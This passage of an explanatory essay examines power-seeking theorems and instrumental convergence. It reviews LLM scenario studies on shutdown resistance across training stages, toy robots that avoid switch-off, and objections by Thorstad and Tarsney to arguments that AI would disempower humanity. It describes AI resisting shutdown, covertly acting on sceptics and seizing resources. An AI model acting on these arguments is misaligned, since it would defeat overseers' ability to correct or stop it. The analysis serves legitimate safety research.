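| 4B Thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| 30B Base | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| 30B Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| 30B Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% |

The Base models, which were not trained to follow instructions, are the hardest to steer. The figures for 30B Instruct match 58 and 2 flagged answers out of 71, but the set has 76 scenarios, so a few answers seem to be missing from the count.

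The main confound is that the ending asks for the behaviour or forbids it. In Pac-Man terms, Hoscilowicz told the player whether to stay alive, rather than exchanging the values of the ghost and the cherry. This shows that a prompt can almost completely produce or suppress the behaviour, at least when the model only has to describe what it would do. There is also no version without an ending, so the rates don't show what these models do by default.

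### The same scenarios at different stages of training

The remaining study, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026), examines the training process. It ran the same 76 scenarios on OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. The model learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the result, such as the answer to a maths problem. The study tested 16 of the released copies, with one answer per scenario from each. GPT-4o scored every answer from 0 to 1 for signs of instrumental behaviour, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as positive.

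| Stage of training | Positive answers out of 76 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 19 | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After preference pairs | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Between the top row and the bottom one, 13 scenarios stopped producing positive answers and 3 started to. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. A larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family fell from 35.5% to 22.4% over the same span. Alparslan and colleagues conclude that this kind of reinforcement learning doesn't steadily increase instrumental behaviour. They suggest that a checker that rewards only correct answers gives a model little reason to gather resources or protect itself.

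They also had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the answers, and report that the two judges agreed on 69% of verdicts on average and on 88% for the final model. Their tables suggest that this check adds no support, which leaves GPT-4o's scores as the only evidence for the rise and fall. For the earliest copy and the final one, the rate of agreement equals exactly the share of answers that GPT-4o didn't flag. The average gap between the judges' scores also equals GPT-4o's average score. Both matches would appear if Gemini had scored nearly every answer close to 0, whether because it found nothing wrong or because something failed in the scoring.

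These scenarios have the same weakness as the earlier ones. In one, an AI organising a climate conference is asked how it would handle sceptics who plan to attend, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". In another, the AI is told that its boss cares only about results and may replace it. Alparslan and colleagues labelled 41 of the 76 prompts as harmful in tone. Harmful tone and two other features of the wording explained only about 15% of the variation in scores, so they don't account for the rise and fall, but they do make the scenarios a poor sample of the goals people give to models.

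The number of positive answers went from 19 to 35 and then to 9, although the scenarios stayed the same. This matters for the counting argument because the share of objectives under which a model shows the behaviour evidently depends on its training so far, which can't be inferred from the structure of the objectives. However, all the copies come from a single training run with one reward scheme, so the experiment doesn't show whether a different reward would have redirected the model.

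Researchers could test this because the intermediate copies are public. They could start several copies from the point just before reinforcement learning and train them in a simulated environment that can end in shutdown or in several other ways, giving the highest reward to a different ending for each copy. They could then put all the copies in a situation that did not occur in training and count how many let someone switch them off.

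## Is keeping options open the same as seeking power over people?

Suppose someone ran that experiment and most of the copies resisted shutdown. How worried we should be would still depend on what they did next, and the theorems don't describe that. The title of the 2021 paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, can cover four different claims:

| Claim | In the 2021 paper | In the 2022 paper |
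|---|---|---|
| An action keeps more options open | Defined through copies | Defined through *n* copies |
| The action raises POWER | Proved for most reward distributions, under conditions | Offered as the intuitive meaning of having a larger option set |
| An agent would take the action | Proved for optimal agents with most goals, under conditions | Proved for retargetable processes with most parameters |
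| The agent would take control from people | Conjectured | Speculated |

The claim in the bottom row has no proof. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They add that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies disempower others. Turner and Tadepalli also believe that capable agents with the wrong values would take power from humanity, but they label this as speculation.

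### A robot that stops one step late

A librarian presses a robot's off switch. The robot can switch off in the hall where it stands, or it can roll into the corridor and switch off one step later at either of two docks. Once off, it stays off.

```
Hall ---> Off in the hall
  |
  +-----> Corridor ---> Off at dock 1
              |
              +-------> Off at dock 2
```

This is the map of the five-state robot with new labels, so the earlier numbers still apply. The corridor has POWER 2/3, compared with 1/2 for being off in the hall, and rolling on is best in the long run in four of the six arrangements. So rolling on keeps more options open, raises POWER and is optimal for most goals. The librarian has to wait a moment, which matters only in a case such as the robot pinning someone to a wall.

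If dock 1 instead stands for "the robot has locked everyone out and runs the building" and dock 2 for "the robot has copied itself to a computer abroad", the corridor's POWER is still 2/3 and the count is still four out of six. The proofs depend only on the map, not on what its states represent, so the results are the same for a short delay and a takeover.

### Thorstad's objections

A philosopher at Vanderbilt University has made the most detailed case against moving from the theorems to human disempowerment. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raised five challenges. His 2026 paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, concentrates on three objections to the 2021 model. Both papers divide the instrumental convergence thesis into claims of increasing strength:

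- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Most people who want a salary don't want to rule the world. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law.

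The bank example has less force against the 2021 model than against Bostrom's informal version. A reward function in the 2021 model can include scruples, by giving a low reward to every state in which the agent has robbed a bank. Any action that is optimal under such a function already takes the scruples into account. Thorstad accepts that the theorems support Goal Pursuit for keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but he disputes the step from there to catastrophe.

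He calls his first objection premise shifting. The case for catastrophe needs agents that pursue power to a disastrous degree, but he reads the 2021 paper as supporting a different premise, that an agent with disastrous goals would resist shutdown. That premise answers the suggestion that we could just switch the machine off, but it assumes the disastrous goals. He is right on the main point, since the theorems are about which states an agent settles in and don't address human disempowerment. But his version of the premise is narrower than the shutdown result, which covers most permuted versions of every goal, including harmless goals such as shelving books. The 2022 paper extends the result to many more decision processes, but its outcome sets are just as abstract, so the objection applies to it too.

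Thorstad also argues that an agent could "seek power" in Turner's sense by shutting itself down, if it regards shutdown as best. This is true for some distributions over goals, and Off had the maximum POWER when the distribution rewarded only Off. But POWER averages over many goals, whereas his paraphrase suggests that it measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its own. For most permuted versions of any distribution, the corridor has more POWER than Off.

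### Dreamland

The objection about threat durability is that a simple redesign would remove the danger. The redesign replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, each standing for something harmless such as counting sheep. If the five-state robot can rest in the Library, the Workshop or any of 98 dream states, and all 100 rewards differ, the best resting place is in Dreamland in 98% of the ways to arrange those rewards among the states. The same reasoning that predicted agents would avoid shutdown now predicts that they will go to Dreamland.

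Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for Turner. If the prediction is right, engineers have an easy fix. If it's wrong, because a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly, we can infer little about shutdown from the number of states either.

The easy fix needs a robot that cares as much about the differences between kinds of sheep-counting as about the differences between real jobs, and nobody who wants a robot to shelve books would build it that way. So the better answer is that the agent would value all the dream states equally. Thorstad thinks this answer abandons the counting argument, but a version of the argument still works. If all the dream states share one reward, there are three rewards to arrange, and Dreamland is best in a third of the arrangements, just as Off was.

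Turner does have to give up the idea that the map alone determines the count. The count also depends on which differences matter to the agent, as it does with goals built from features.

### Values an agent could have had

Thorstad's remaining objection is that permuted goals are "motivationally inert", meaning they don't influence what an agent does. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* illustrates this with an eight-state environment from the 2021 paper, where an agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms. The agent values shutdown at 3, two places in the left room at 2 each, two places in the right room at 1 each, and everything else at 0, so she shuts herself down.

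There are 1,680 ways to assign those eight numbers to the eight states. For an agent that cares only about the long run, shutdown is strictly best in 321 of them, or 19%. But this agent acts on her own values, so the other 1,679 arrangements play no part in her reasoning. Turner wouldn't disagree, since he writes in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* that the post describes a regularity across goals and doesn't show readers when to seek power for their own goals.

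The number of permutations could still matter if the agent might easily have had different values. Thorstad doubts this for any agent with a reasonable ability to learn values. Someone who helps an old lady across the street doesn't do so by luck, even though swapping the values they place on helping and robbing her would make them a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to their possible actions increases the number of permutations that favour crime, but it doesn't make them any more likely to commit a crime.

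This is the problem of unequal weights again, because the permuted goals have almost no weight. The training process could still be retargetable, since an engineer who trained a new robot and rewarded it for robbing instead of helping might well get one that robs people.

How much weight to give harmful goals depends on how well AI systems learn human values. As evidence that they learn them well, Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, the model refused and gave moral reasons. But this was one conversation, and the question described the atrocity explicitly. It doesn't show how an agent would behave over a long task in which the harm was a side effect nobody had mentioned.

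The 2024 paper raises two further objections. The first is that the models treat AI agents as clever enough to overpower humanity yet simple enough for basic reinforcement learning to describe. This counts against the 2021 paper more than the 2022 one, which covers any process with a suitable input. The second is that the modelled agents lack moral understanding or motivation, which is again about how much weight harmful goals have.

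### When power attracts an agent with unknown goals

The philosopher Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the convergence thesis. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* he replaces the MDP with a decision tree, in which choices and chance events lead to one of finitely many outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility. Its utility function comes from a random draw that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no function, and has zero probability of making the agent indifferent between all outcomes. Like Gallow, Tarsney assumes the equal treatment of outcomes.

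An agent's power, for Tarsney, is the set of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about. He compares two positions, X and Y, in four ways:

| X gives more power than Y if | A random agent choosing between them |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others | is more likely to choose X |
| Y's lotteries all lie strictly inside the range that X offers | almost certainly chooses X |
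| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others, once we relabel the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose X as Y |
| Y's lotteries all lie strictly inside X's range once we relabel the outcomes | is more likely to choose X |

The top row gives a simple argument for survival. An agent that stays on can, with some idealisation, get the same result as shutdown by doing nothing, so it keeps that lottery and has others too. This argument needs no copies, so irregular chances don't affect it. But it only works if the agent can get the shutdown result later without losing anything. The robot that might get stuck in the Hall on its way to another room couldn't, because starting the trip meant giving up Off.

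Most real choices are harder, because each option rules out something that the other allows. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One position lets the agent eliminate any outcome, leaving the other nine with a chance of 1/9 each. The other position lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each:

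| Agent's utilities | Value of eliminating one outcome | Value of boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for one outcome, 1 for the other nine | 1 | 11/12 |
| 1 for one outcome, 0 for the other nine | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, and an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Both kinds of goal treat the ten outcomes symmetrically. We can't predict what an agent will choose unless we know which kind is more common.

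The prediction is firmer when an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No other position is better for any goal, and near-absolute power is almost as good. How much an agent would risk to gain such power depends on how well it expects to do without it. Suppose its best outcome is worth 1 and a failed attempt is worth 0. If it can expect 0.1 without seeking power, an attempt is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 10%, but if it can expect 0.9, the chance has to be above 90%.

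Tarsney therefore expects the incentive to be strong for superhuman agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, unless their prospects are already very good or an attempt would make them lose a lot. He expects it to be much less informative in a world like ours, where nobody can get close to absolute power and seeking power brings risks and rules out options such as a quiet private life. An agent might also dislike power-seeking in itself, but if we know nothing about its preferences, we have no more reason to expect a dislike than a liking.

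### The case from shutdown and resources

Defenders of the theorems can reply that avoiding shutdown is already a way of taking control from people. Turner and colleagues write that agents which maximise average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". If the librarian's robot never switches off, instead of stopping one step late, she has lost control of it for good, even if it spends its time shelving books. Beyond the theorem, this part of the reply needs only an agent with one of the goals that favour staying on, a person who tries to switch it off, and some way for the agent to prevent that.

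If people can't switch off an AI system, it doesn't follow that they would lose control of anything else. Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. AI systems might hold illegitimate power over people, people might lose the ability to build flourishing lives, or they might lose their say in the decisions that shape civilisation. A book-shelving robot that nobody can switch off causes none of these on a large scale.

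Defenders extend the argument from one robot to civilisation by appealing to resources. Turner and Tadepalli note that states with high POWER generally lead to a wide range of other states, so they tend to give access to larger sets of options. Money, computers and energy often give the same kind of access. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argued that power is "almost by definition" very useful for achieving objectives. An agent whose faulty objectives make it behave in unintended ways will therefore usually have a reason to gain and keep power.

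Carlsmith's argument applies to agents that already have problematic objectives, so it doesn't need most possible goals to favour power. The difficulty of avoiding such objectives is a separate premise. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* replies that an AI could be misaligned in a harmless way, for example by caring slightly too much about whether people drink green tea. To disempower humanity, it would have to care far too little about disempowerment, or value its own goal so highly that the achievable gains outweighed the harm. The theorems don't show that training will produce such an agent.

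In 2015 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled resources directly, with an agent that can move them between regions of a universe, one of which contains humanity. As Thorstad explains, they proved that an agent indifferent to a region will strip it whenever it can use the resources better elsewhere. An agent that cares about the region will still strip it if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. In their simplest example, the agent can destroy a useful bit in one region to create one in another. If it gives a bit weight 1 in the human region and weight 2 elsewhere, it gains 1 from each transfer out of the human region. If bits in the human region have weight 3 instead, it gains by transferring bits in.

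Thorstad objects that designers would presumably give humanity a large weight, and that nothing in the model shows otherwise. Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought a large weight wouldn't be enough, because the agent would still rearrange the human region to suit its own preferences. The model shows how an agent with given weights would treat people but, like Turner's theorems, it doesn't show how likely those weights are.

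An agent can gain resources without leaving people with fewer, and disempowering people can reduce the agent's own options. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering people would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

### One agent's POWER and everyone else's

In a single-agent MDP, people are part of the environment. A librarian who might press the off switch appears as a fixed probability of moving to Off. She has no goals, she doesn't change her behaviour when the robot's policy changes, and the formula for POWER includes only the robot's value function. The model therefore can't represent the robot gaining power at her expense.

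To express it, we have to measure the librarian's POWER too. Suppose that anyone who can get through a locked door can choose between the Library and the Workshop, and that everyone else can reach only the Library. As before, a choice of two rooms gives POWER 2/3 and a single room gives 1/2. The robot could gain access in three ways:

| What the robot does | Robot's POWER | Librarian's POWER |
|---|---|---|
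| Takes the librarian's only key | 1/2 to 2/3 | 2/3 to 1/2 |
| Copies the librarian's key | 1/2 to 2/3 | 2/3 to 2/3 |
| Unlocks the door when neither has a key | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/2 to 2/3 |

The robot's own MDP can be identical in all three rows, so a theorem about that MDP applies equally to a robot that robs the librarian and one that lets her in.

Tarsney gives an extreme example in which power isn't scarce. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept anyone else's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the order. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't give way.

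Game theory makes this precise when two players' payoffs always add up to the same total and each player is already responding as well as possible to the other. Neither can do better by changing strategy, so the most each can get is their current payoff, and the two payoffs add up to the fixed total. Between any two such situations, one player's best attainable payoff can rise only if the other's falls. When people share a building with a robot, their payoffs and the robot's rarely add up to a fixed total. For example, a copied key makes the robot better off without making the librarian worse off.

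Turner's series *The Causes of Power-seeking and Instrumental Convergence* includes a post on generalising POWER to games with several agents. In simulations by Harris and colleagues, a human and an AI with unrelated goals tended to compete for useful positions in a grid.

Turner and colleagues also cite experiments that use a different measure, empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. A computer-controlled character that minimises the human player's empowerment acts as an opponent, and one that maximises it is helpful. The human's empowerment was the character's objective in those experiments, whereas the conjecture about AI is that an agent with an unrelated objective would reduce people's power as a side effect. Proving the conjecture would require a model in which people have goals and POWER of their own, and a count of how many of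 the agent's possible goals lead it to take the key instead of copying it.
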